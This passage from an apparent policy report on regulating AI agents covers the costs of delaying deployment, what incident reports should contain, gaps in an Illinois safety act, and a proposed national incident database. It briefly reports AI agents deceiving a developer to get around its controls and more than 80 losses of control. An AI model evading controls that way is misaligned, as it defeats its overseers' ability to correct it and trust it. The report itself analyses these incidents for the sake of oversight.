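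Delaying deployment can also cause harm. At the hypothetical firm with a strong test pipeline, the agent prevented 3 escaped defects a month, so a six-month delay would let 18 more through. At the firm without the pipeline, the agent added 50 a month, so the same delay would prevent 300. If lawmakers had to delay either every firm or none, delay would be better unless at least about 94% of firms were like the first. But they can instead require a test of each firm's controls, and a two-week test would let only one or two more defects through at the strong firm. Even a firm that fails the test could use an agent to propose security repairs, as long as its reviewers have time to read them.

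Uncertainty also delays adoption. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. Clear requirements, or insurance that pays out, might persuade some of them to adopt it sooner.

### What incident reports need to include

Regulators could replace some of the correlational evidence with better data if firms reported incidents in a useful form. The most important missing number is how many actions the agents took. Suppose that in a year, firms with strong tests report 12 incidents over 600,000 agent actions, and firms with weak tests report 8 over 100,000. The incident counts alone would make strong tests look harmful, but the firms with strong tests had only 2 incidents per 100,000 actions, compared with 8 at the firms with weak tests.

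A report should also give the agent's version and permissions, the class of action that caused the harm, the controls in place at the time, and the severity of the damage. It should include how long the firm took to notice, because firms with good monitoring report failures that others miss. Firms without incidents also have to report their controls and how many actions their agents took. Otherwise, a regulator who learned that 70% of incidents happened at firms with AI reviewers couldn't tell whether AI reviewers are dangerous or just common.

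Current laws require much less. The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires a developer to report the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and a short description. The public form also covers whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Neither covers the number of actions or the controls in place.

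Many serious events would not qualify anyway. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injury and far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Voluntary disclosure leaves gaps too. According to the complaint that Xinhua summarizes, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had made only 27 of them public.

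CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the US system for reporting aviation safety problems. It calls this the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on, because insurers can't set prices without knowing how often losses happen and how large they are. Descriptions of incidents can help even without a count of actions. Trout and colleagues cite a project that pooled insurers' files on malpractice claims against anaesthetists and used them to develop new safety measures. But files about operations that went wrong can't show how often each precaution worked, so a database for agents would need both descriptions and counts.

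It might be useful even with few incidents. In the example with 12 and 8 incidents, the margin of error around the fourfold difference runs from about 1.6 to 9.8 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Only a study that assigned the controls at random could show that the tests caused the difference, but a regulator could see which differences were large enough to justify such a study.
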